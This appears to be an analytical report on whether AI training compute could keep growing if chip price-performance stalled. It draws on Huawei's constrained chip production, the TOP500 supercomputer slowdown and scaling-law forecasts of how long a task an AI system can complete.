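| Needed to keep training compute growing 5-fold | 3.65× | 5.0× |

Hao and Merrill compare all four bounds with 5-fold growth. They conclude that training expenditure is already growing too fast at γ = 0, and that after a stall it would be growing too fast even at γ = −1. But the 5-fold figure is growth in FLOP, and their bounds are in dollars, since they define training expenditure as 6nd/E. While hardware improves, 5-fold growth in compute needs only 5 / 1.37, or 3.65-fold, growth in spending. That is within both bounds for improving hardware, so their first conclusion doesn't follow. The same correction changes the value of γ at which current growth just becomes profitable from −0.77 to about −0.62.

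Their conclusion about a stall still holds after the correction. With hardware stalled, 5-fold growth in compute would need 5-fold growth in spending, which is above the limit of 4.7. The margin is small, and their formula puts the limit at 4.8 if α is exactly 0.3. The 4.2-fold growth since 2018 would be under the limit at γ = −1 but not at γ = 0.

The bound of 3 at γ = 0 is also much too generous. Writing ρ for the number of training tokens per parameter, and leaving out the cost of serving customers, the most profitable spending on training is

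6ρn² / E = (αω² / 4δ) × ln q

The cost of serving customers only lowers this. If better methods multiply a by a constant factor each year, ln q rises by about the same amount annually, so training spending rises by a roughly fixed sum a year and its percentage growth shrinks towards zero. At γ = −0.5, halfway between the two cases, Hao and Merrill's formula limits growth to 1.9-fold a year with hardware stalled, though they expect that someone could tighten the bounds. If the price of computing stays flat, rapid exponential growth in training spending is therefore profitable only if the value to customers rises almost in proportion to quality.

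All of these growth rates depend on training methods continuing to improve. If methods stalled along with hardware, the most profitable level of spending would stop growing too. If developers ran short of training data, the best model size would depend only on the data and the methods, so a stall in chips would not change it.

The model's biggest simplification is that the company has no competitors. A company that risks losing customers to a competitor's better AI model may spend more than a monopolist would. The model also leaves out limits on borrowing, which for the next few years look tighter than the 3-fold or 4.7-fold bounds, since the capex of the four largest buyers is growing less than 2-fold a year.

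### If funding stops rising

If the length of training runs and the split of the budget stay the same, a developer's training compute grows by the growth in its spending multiplied by the growth in price-performance. At the recent pace of about 4.2-fold a year, training compute rises a thousandfold in just under five years. If investors stopped raising the budget, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, and at 49% a year the same increase would take 17 years.

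In the flat-price scenario, that remaining growth is zero, which leaves only the limited gains of the freeze case.

A funding plateau could also cause the stall in chips, because chip sales fund the research needed to design better ones. But Nvidia could keep raising its research budget for years on flat sales if its shareholders accepted lower profits. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, and its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion.

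### Money and factories have to grow in step

The price of computing stays flat only if spending and chip output grow at about the same rate. If capex followed the 77% path while chip output followed the slow path, buyers would spend $7.1 trillion on 100 million H100e in 2030. Each would cost about 2.5 times as much as in 2026, and most of the extra money would go to the companies that sell chips and memory.

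If the four companies spent only their own operating cash, about $1.6 trillion in 2030, the same 100 million H100e would have to sell for about 46% less than in 2026. Sellers could accept lower margins for a while, but they would probably also cancel expansions, so output would fall short of the slow path.

Long supply contracts could make such a fall in prices abrupt. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had committed by October 2026 to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, with $203 billion of this due in its 2028 financial year. If customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still have to buy many of those parts and would have a strong reason to discount the chips it made from them.

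### How far margins could fall

Computing could get cheaper without better chips if sellers took less profit. Gross margin is the share of the price that is left after production costs, so:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100 at a 75% margin, $50 at a 50% margin and $25 at no margin. Removing a 75% margin therefore halves the price twice. After that, the price can't fall further unless production gets cheaper. By comparison, better chips recently halved the price of computing every 1.7 years.

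Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. At the prices Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, Epoch AI's data show that Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 about 1.9 times. Part of the gap probably reflects Nvidia's margin, and part comes from the chips' designs. The two chips made up only about 5% of spending on accelerators at the end of 2025, so most buyers were still paying Nvidia's margin.

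A stall would probably make that margin harder to defend. Nvidia's customers pay extra partly because each new generation of its chips beats competitors' latest ones, and competitors would catch up if Nvidia's chips stopped improving. Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, and Business Standard relays reports that these sales could bring in $75 billion in 2027. But Nvidia might still keep its margin, because many developers have written their software for its chips and Google may prefer to charge almost as much as Nvidia does.

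Cheaper chips also lower only part of the cost of an AI data centre. If accelerators made up 60% of that cost (a round number), halving their price would cut the total by 30%, and a dollar would buy about 1.4 times as much computing.

TSMC's margin has less effect on the price of an accelerator. Its gross margin fell from 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 to 66.4% in the third, mainly because it was starting up N2 production, according to Market Business News. About $25 of every $100 that Nvidia takes in covers production. Memory accounts for an average of 63% of spending on AI chip components. At that share, at most about $9 of the $25 would go to TSMC and the other suppliers, and about $3 of that would cover TSMC's own costs.

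TSMC also needs its profit to build factories. Its third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, a rate of about $187 billion a year. If it cut prices until its gross margin was 50%, its gross profit would fall to about $63 billion a year, roughly equal to its 2026 capital budget. It would still have some room, because its costs include non-cash depreciation, but it could hardly pay for growth of 25% a year while giving up much of its margin.

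### Paid-off factories and experience

Wafers get cheaper to make once a factory has written off its machines. *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), by the research firm TechInsights, treats a factory's age, remaining depreciation, size and location as factors in the cost of a 5 nm wafer. Normally, AI designers have moved to a newer node by the time a factory has written off its machines. If chips stopped improving, they could stay on the same node and benefit from the lower cost.

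The saving from written-off machines comes slowly while the industry is expanding, because most fabs are new. If machines take five years to write off, the share of capacity that is fully written off is the yearly growth factor to the power of −5. That is about 5% of capacity at 1.8-fold yearly growth, 33% at 25% growth, and all of it once growth has stopped for five years. If depreciation made up half the cost of a wafer (an illustrative figure), the average cost would fall by 3%, 16% and 50% respectively. TSMC's costs account for $3 of the price of a $100 chip, so even the largest saving is about $1.50, unless companies further along the chain also cut their prices.

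Producers also learn from experience. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with every doubling of the total number of units ever made, a pattern called Wright's law. On the slow path, the total number of H100e ever sold would rise from 20 million at the end of 2025 to about 340 million at the end of 2030, which is about four doublings. Production cost would fall by about 19% if each doubling saved 5%, and by almost half if each saved 15%.

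The lower figure seems more likely for chips of an unchanging design. Much of the historical fall in chip costs came from shrinking transistors, which would stop in a stall. Factories have also already made N3 and N5 wafers for phones in large numbers, so their cumulative output would double fewer times than the count of AI chips suggests.

### What prices did in 2025 and 2026

By Epoch AI's estimates, a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 bought about 25% more performance at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, after adjusting for inflation, or about 8% more a year with no change in the chip. But Nvidia released better chips during that time, which gave buyers a reason to ask for discounts. Without better chips, the H100 might have kept its price.

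Input prices started to rise in 2026. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026), relaying Nikkei, reported in July that TSMC had agreed with its customers to raise wafer prices by up to 10% in 2027 to cover dearer materials, equipment and overseas factories. NOWnews' *iPhone明年恐又漲？* relays smaller figures from DigiTimes, along with TSMC's reply that it doesn't comment on prices and sets them strategically rather than opportunistically. Asianet Newsable's *After TSMC, Samsung Is Also Reportedly Planning To Hike Chip Prices* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Samsung plans increases too. For packaging, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that TSMC is considering a 20% rise.

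| Product | Reported increase | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC wafers, advanced and mature nodes | up to 10% | from 2027 | TechNews |
| TSMC wafers, overall | 3–6%, more for N2 and N3 | from January 2027 | NOWnews |
| TSMC capacity beyond a customer's allocation | up to 25% | under consideration for 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC advanced packaging | up to 20% | under consideration | Tom's Hardware |
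| Samsung 4 nm wafers, US and Chinese customers | 10–15% | July 2026 | Asianet Newsable |
| Samsung memory for Apple | 30–40% above the third quarter of 2026 | first quarter of 2027 | NOWnews |

TSMC has not confirmed any of its reported price increases, and the two reports on its wafer prices give different figures. Even the larger increase would add little to the price of an accelerator. If wafers and packaging cost Nvidia at most $9 of every $100 in sales, a 10% increase in those costs would add less than $1 per $100.

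Memory matters far more. If it accounts for about $16 of the $100, the 121% rise in HBM prices that TrendForce expects for 2027 would add about $19. The chip's price would rise 19% if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, and 76% if it kept the same percentage margin. Both figures are probably too high, because part of the 121% rise is for faster memory and Nvidia has signed multi-year supply contracts.

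Nvidia has so far absorbed the higher costs on orders it had already accepted. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. At unchanged prices, that implies an 11% to 15% rise in production costs per dollar of sales. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, called this the bottom. Nvidia plans to set new prices in the following financial year and expects a margin of 72% to 73%. If costs stayed at the January level, a price rise of about 2% to 5% would bring the margin to 72.5%, but the company hasn't said how large the increases will be.

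The price of a given chip therefore looks more likely to rise than to fall in 2027. SpaceX plans to raise its capital spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. Adding this to the forecasts for the four largest buyers gives spending growth of 56% to 76%. If prices rose 10%, that spending would buy only 42% to 60% more computing.

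## What happened where computing had to grow on chips that barely improved?

No industry has yet had to grow on chips that stopped improving, but two groups of buyers have come close. China's AI companies increasingly depend on domestic chips, which US export controls limit to older manufacturing processes. Owners of scientific supercomputers have seen slower gains since about 2008.

Neither case matches the flat-price scenario exactly. Chinese buyers seem to have paid a roughly flat price for computing in 2025 and 2026, but chipmakers couldn't produce as much as they wanted. Supercomputer owners could buy as many chips as they could pay for and power, but those chips were still improving.

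### More chips in place of better ones

US export controls keep extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's main advanced contract chipmaker, exposes the finest layers several times with older deep-ultraviolet machines. This slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5 nm process this decade, according to its analysis of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

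Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's CloudMatrix 384 system, which links 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 general-purpose processors through one fast network. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Nvidia's system of the same period, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. The table uses estimates from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025).

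| Measure | Huawei's system relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 5.3× |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second (300 against 180 quadrillion) | 1.7× |
| Memory capacity | 3.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1× |
| Electricity use | 4.1× |
| Electricity per operation | 2.5× |

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a slightly lower efficiency gap of 2.3×. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* reports that Nvidia's system is even faster with shorter number formats, so the 16-bit comparison probably favors Huawei.

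The larger network is itself expensive because it needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for every chip. Nvidia announced a similar 256-GPU system in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optics and the extra layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. If Nvidia's own chips stopped improving, it would have more reason to accept those drawbacks.

The system works well for inference. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, ran the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 on it. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second while keeping the wait per token below 50 milliseconds. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 tokens a second per GPU on Nvidia's H800. But Huawei's number comes from a test with fixed input lengths and DeepSeek's from a live service, so the 5% gap is weak evidence that Huawei's chip is faster.

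Training has gone worse. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek later optimised its V4 model to run on Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips by the end of 2026 and 15,488 a year later. At that size it can't give every chip a full-speed connection to every other, so data going to distant chips has to share links. Adding chips will then help only if developers can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

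### How much computing an SMIC wafer yields

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ widely. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give what they call a conservative figure of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts output for all of China at under 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026. The gap may not be due to idle lines, since SMIC as a whole ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*.

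Yields are also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that yields are roughly 20% for the largest dies (single pieces of silicon) that SMIC makes for Cambricon, one of Huawei's competitors. Yield falls steeply with size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70%, while an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would yield 12%.

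The same formula gives 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip of 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason.

About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer, and each Ascend 950 needs two good ones. One SMIC wafer would then supply about 14 chips at a 20% yield or 24 at 35%. Those chips would equal 7 to 12 H100e, compared with about 32 from an N3 wafer. The older process therefore gives a fifth to two-fifths as much computing per wafer, less than Dwarkesh Patel's guess of half for a 7 nm fab.

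Even so, wafer supply does not limit Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects about 1.1 million Ascend 950s, which would take between 3,600 and 6,400 wafers a month, at most about a third of the lowest capacity estimate.

### Memory ran short before wafers did

Processors were the first bottleneck. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues say that SMIC struggled to start production, and that Huawei got about 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of the export controls. Huawei relied on these dies through 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025 SMIC could make enough dies, but Huawei couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

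Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month after the US announced controls on HBM in December 2024, before the controls took full effect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected Huawei's output to drop to around 300,000 chips in 2026, once this stock ran out.

Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Part of the stock lasted longer than expected, and Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks uses memory closer to the low-power DRAM in phones. The table gives Epoch AI's chip estimates, with H100e calculated from its ratings.

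| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM (950PR) | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled (910C and 950DT) | 510,000 | 380,000 |
| Chinese HBM (950DT) | 240,000 | 120,000 |

Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) contradicts parts of this. It lists the 950PR with Huawei-designed HBM, though Huawei hasn't said who makes it. It also reported in late November that no Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had yields of 20% to 30% on its newest type, against about 70% at SK Hynix. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high.

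Using Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold. Weak processors would therefore increasingly replace memory as Huawei's main handicap.

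### What better chips mean on Huawei's roadmap

Huawei's chips are still improving. According to its published plans, performance will double with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028, when memory bandwidth would also be 3.6 times that of the 950DT. But SMIC's next process raises transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the remaining gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and a chip with three times the total die area takes roughly three times as much silicon to make.

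The 950 provides only about 6% more computing power than the 910C for the same area of processor silicon. Epoch AI rates a whole 950 lower, at about 0.5 H100e compared with about 0.8 for a 910C, because the newer chip is smaller.

Huawei's long-term answer is to stack processor dies on top of one another, a design it calls LogicFolding and plans to use in an Ascend chip in 2030. Stacking shortens the wiring, and Huawei reports a 41% cut in power for a phone chip that uses it. But two stacked dies still take up two dies' worth of wafer. The density figures in Huawei's plans count only the chip's footprint, so they overstate the saving in silicon.

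Prices match the flat-price scenario most closely. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 1.6-fold, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. If an Ascend 910B, which has one die, counts as half a 910C, Huawei's computing output grows about 1.5-fold, from 580,000 to 880,000 H100e. Revenue per H100e would then be about $13,000 to $14,000 in both years. This measure is crude because the 2026 revenue is a forecast from May and Huawei may keep some of its chips.

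Scarcity has since pushed prices up. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported in September that the price of an Ascend 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000. The new 950DT will cost more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), an increase of 20% to 50% in under two months. Chinese chipmakers often buy HBM on the grey market at several times what foreign buyers pay. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which gave Nvidia's B300 3.4 times the 4-bit performance per dollar. At the reported price, the B300 has about 6 times the performance per dollar.

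### State support and plentiful power

The Chinese government supports its chip industry by funding it, setting targets and pushing companies to replace Nvidia's products, which gives Huawei customers even when its chips are worse value. Big Fund III, a state investment fund, put $2 billion into CXMT. The worldwide memory shortage helped CXMT earn almost ten times that amount, a net profit of $19.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

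TrendForce also relays a more ambitious government target of another 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. If all 600,000 wafers a month then carried Ascend 950s at a 35% yield, China would make almost 90 million H100e a year, close to what the slow path assumes for the whole world in 2030. Limited memory supply makes that impossible. Even on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese HBM, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030.

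Electricity has limited Huawei much less. Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that China is short of silicon, not power, having added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. Huawei can therefore sell systems that waste power. But it also makes too few chips to test the power supply much. The world's existing stock needs about 0.7 kW per H100e. If Huawei's chips need 2.5 times that, those made in 2026 need only about 1.5 GW. If China matched the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, the new chips would need about 40 GW at the same efficiency.

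### The supercomputer slowdown

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, by how quickly they solve a large system of equations. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015), its compilers Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues present the list as a source of data on technological trends. Two trends on the list changed, five years apart.

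Growth slowed first among the slowest machines. eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends* reports that the speed of the 500th-ranked supercomputer grew 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55% a year after that, reaching 204 trillion operations a second in late 2015. Slides from the NLA Group (2021), a research group in numerical mathematics, give its speed in 2021 as 1,520 trillion operations a second, which implies that growth since 2015 had slowed further, to about 43% a year.

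Growth in the combined performance of all 500 systems on the TOP500 list slowed in June 2013. Until then, a few very large new machines had made up for slower growth at the bottom of the list, its compilers said in The Register (2014). The total grew 41% a year from mid-2015 to mid-2021, down from an average of 78% a year from 1993 to 2015. The Next Platform (2015) reported that by 2015 owners were replacing machines more slowly than at any time since the list began.

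Systems therefore got older. According to the TOP500 website, the average system's time on the list had tripled since 2008, to about double the historical average. TOP500's 2018 slides mark 7.6 months on the chart of average age. If that was the earlier norm, the average rose to between 15 and 23 months.

These ages don't show when owners switched their machines off, because a system leaves the list once 500 others are faster. It stays longer when the entry threshold rises more slowly, even if its owner's plans haven't changed. A machine that starts at a given multiple of the threshold stays for a time proportional to 1 / ln(the threshold's annual growth factor). Slowing that growth from 90% a year to between 43% and 55% lengthens the stay by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, which accounts for a good part of the tripling. Later replacement probably explains much of the rest. According to the NLA Group's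 slides, owners had less incentive to upgrade.

### Slower chips or flat budgets?

Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's compilers, blames the end of Dennard scaling, as The Next Platform (2019) reported. Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor cut its power use in proportion to its area, so designers could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without making it hotter. When that stopped, extra speed began to require extra electricity. TOP500 adds that an owner whose building has reached its power limit must build a bigger one, wait for more efficient hardware or move work to the cloud.

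The timing supports his explanation. The slowdown at the bottom of the list began with the 2008 recession but persisted long after the economy recovered, which is hard to explain by budgets alone. Slower chip improvement also affected owners in many countries, whose budgets moved separately.

The total performance of the TOP500 supercomputers kept growing quickly for five years after 2008 because some governments paid for exceptionally large machines, and it slowed when few new ones followed. More spending could therefore offset slower chip improvement for a while. AI companies did the same on a larger scale, and Epoch AI attributes about half of the growth in their leading systems to extra chips. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because AI systems also gained from shorter number formats, while the TOP500 test requires 64-bit numbers.

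The list doesn't record what owners paid, so it can't give an exact split. The best reading is that slower chips reduced what a constant budget could buy, and few owners increased their budgets to make up the difference. An industry with growing budgets could have avoided much of the slowdown, though it would have needed larger buildings and more power.

### What a richer industry could do differently

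Huawei's systems and the early TOP500 years both suggest that buyers can use more chips in place of better ones, at least for a time. Networks, power supplies and software have to grow too, so the cost is higher than the chip count implies. On CloudMatrix, extra chips sped up inference more readily than training. Expansion would be easier in a global stall in chip improvement, because developers would be adding copies of chips as good as Rubin, with mature software and efficient factory processes.

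The evidence on lifetimes is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Supercomputer owners kept machines longer while new ones were still getting much faster, so under the replacement rule they would have even more reason to do so if progress stopped. But some of them were waiting for more efficient hardware, which would not come in a real stall, so owners with money might buy sooner.

Both cases also benefited from progress elsewhere. Huawei used TSMC's dies, Samsung's memory and foreign factory tools, and supercomputer owners bought chips that much larger markets had paid to develop. A worldwide stall would remove that help, so in this respect both cases look too favourable as guides to one.

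Limited budgets make these cases look too unfavourable. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in all of 2026, about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter. Most supercomputer owners are public laboratories and universities, which can't raise their budgets by selling the results. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* also notes that the Top500 list covers only machines whose owners submit test results, and many of the largest AI clusters never appear on it.

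Bigger budgets would help most with the supercomputer owners' problem, since companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year can pay for new buildings and power plants. They would help less with Huawei's memory shortage. Export controls made that shortage far worse, but memory makers outside China can't expand quickly either, however much buyers pay.

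## How long could methods that depend on scale keep improving?

Once spending and factory output level off, new chips add roughly the same amount of computing power each year, but methods that depend on scale need several times as much compute for each further gain of the same size as they did for the one before.

### Why equal gains need multiplied compute

Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to models of many sizes to describe how performance depends on compute. *The Transistor Cliff*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, was an early article on what would happen to AI if chips stopped improving. It cites a scaling law that OpenAI found in 2020, in which ten times as much compute lowers a language model's loss by about 11%. Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from real text. Another tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by 11%, so a hundredfold increase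 lowers the original loss by about 21%.

It is hard to say what an 11% lower loss means in practice. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score, gives a better idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the score rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, though better training methods supplied part of that gap.

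At the recent growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold every 1.6 years. The same increase takes far longer if owners add a fixed amount of computing power each year. If they start with one unit, add one a year and never lose a chip, the stock reaches 10 units after 9 years, 100 after 99 and 1,000 after 999, so each tenfold increase takes ten times as long as the last. Real chips do fail, so with constant additions the stock eventually stops growing.

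### One path that combines the routes

In an illustrative path that combines the routes, purchases of computing power grow 2.7-fold a year until 2026. The price of computing power then stays flat, and purchases grow 77% a year until 2028, matching the increase in capital spending that the four largest buyers planned for 2026. After that, purchases stay constant.

If purchases in 2026 are 1, they are 1.77 in 2027 and 3.13 a year from 2028 onwards. The stock at the end of 2026 is 1 + 1/2.7 + 1/2.7² and so on, or about 1.58. If chips last five years, the stock at the end of 2032 is five years of purchases at 3.13, or about 10 times the 2026 stock. If they last ten years, the stock keeps growing until 2037 and reaches about 20 times the 2026 stock. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a 10-fold increase would take about two years and a 20-fold increase about two and a half.

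This path requires buyers to acquire about 80 million H100e every year from 2028, roughly the annual number that the slow wafer path reaches in 2029, and to spend about $2.3 trillion a year on them indefinitely. The next table varies the assumptions. Its last column shows how many years growth of 3.3-fold a year would take to produce the same stocks.

| Purchases after 2026 | Stock relative to 2026, five-year lives | Stock relative to 2026, ten-year lives | Years of recent growth |
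|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at once | 3× by 2030 | 6× by 2035 | 1.0–1.5 |
| 37% a year to 2028, then constant | 6× by 2032 | 12× by 2037 | 1.5–2.1 |
| 77% a year to 2028, then constant | 10× by 2032 | 20× by 2037 | 1.9–2.5 |
| Slow wafer path to 2030, then constant | 13× by 2034 | 25× by 2039 | 2.1–2.7 |
| 77% a year to 2028, then 25% a year | 16× by 2032 | 66× by 2037 | 2.3–3.5 |
| 77% a year to 2030, then constant | 31× by 2034 | 62× by 2039 | 2.9–3.5 |

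Only the path with 25% growth is still rising at the dates shown. That rate is close to what the world's fleet of EUV machines could support. It matters more than chip lifetimes, since even with five-year lives the stock on that path would be about 50 times its 2026 size in 2037. The scenario in the bottom row requires $7.1 trillion of spending in 2030, more than the companies could fund on any forecast described so far.

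Developers can also get more compute for a single training run from a given stock of chips. They could raise utilisation from 20% to 35%, train for 10.9 months instead of 100 days, and put 20% of the world's chips on one run instead of 5%. Together these changes would multiply the compute of a run by about 23, but none of them can be repeated to the same extent. Combined with a stock 10 or 20 times as large, they would increase the compute of the largest run 230-fold to 460-fold. At the recent growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, that increase would take about four years.

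### From compute to the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability by task length, which it calls the time horizon. It times how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a link between this measure and compute from two equations:

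Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the task length, C is the compute of the training run, and E is the compute the developer uses for experiments. A is the quality of the algorithms, scaled so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The equation for dA/dt comes from the economics of research. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as A rises.

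If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, it follows that

growth of task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

with growth measured on a logarithmic scale. Here γ is the percentage by which tasks lengthen when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Task length and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if γ was constant. Task length then grows in proportion to compute, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length.

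To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but not in algorithms, so they used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They inferred task lengths for Qwen from benchmark scores and ran METR's tasks directly on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for Meta's having trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the tasks a model can complete about 2.8 times as long if nothing else changes.

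Two model families are thin evidence, and the line bends down slightly at the top. The test also doesn't check the more contestable equation. It compares models that share the same algorithms, so it can't show whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms depends only on experimental compute, and they acknowledge that this rules out software improving itself on a fixed number of chips.

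One forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, extended at the final year's growth rate. Compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed more because the easier ones are reached before the slowdown begins.

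Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. If γ falls as compute rises, as the bend in the line suggests it might, systems that can do week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

### The same forecast at a flat price

Whitfill and colleagues assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so their slowdown comes entirely from OpenAI's budget. A flat price would remove that improvement as well. Proportionality makes it easy to rework the doubling time of task length:

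new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old growth factor of compute) / ln(new growth factor)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. If purchases level off in 2028, the world's stock grows about 1.5-fold in 2029 and 1.3-fold in 2030, so a developer with a constant share of it would see its compute grow roughly 1.35-fold a year around the turn of the decade. Compute would then take 4.6 times as long to grow by the same factor. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps the same relationship to compute, its doubling time would also become 4.6 times as long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, which would become about 18 months. The seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025 would become 32 months.

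The dates depend heavily on the choice of starting point. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the best systems complete 16-hour tasks half the time (a round number for illustration). A working month, at about 167 hours, is about ten times as long. If the four-month doubling is the right guide, the stock has to grow about 4.8-fold before systems complete month-long tasks half the time. It does so during 2029, about a year later than under the old trend. If the seven-month doubling is the right guide, the stock has to grow 15-fold, which happens in 2034 if chips last ten years and never happens if they last five.

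The recent speed-up does not fit the model well. Under strict proportionality, compute would have to grow about 11-fold a year, up from 4-fold, to cut the doubling time from seven months to four. No such jump appears in the data. OpenAI's compute kept growing at a steady rate, and by Epoch AI's count the growth of new capacity worldwide has slowed since 2023. Something other than the quantity of compute must have sped up progress.

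Reasoning models, which spend more computing on each answer, may explain part of the speed-up. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the switch to them was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute for pretraining, the main training stage. At a slope of 0.45, that is about 1.5 doublings of task length. Over two years, a four-month doubling time produces about 2.6 more doublings than a seven-month one, so reasoning models could explain more than half of the speed-up. If so, progress may fall back towards the slower trend once developers have used up that gain.

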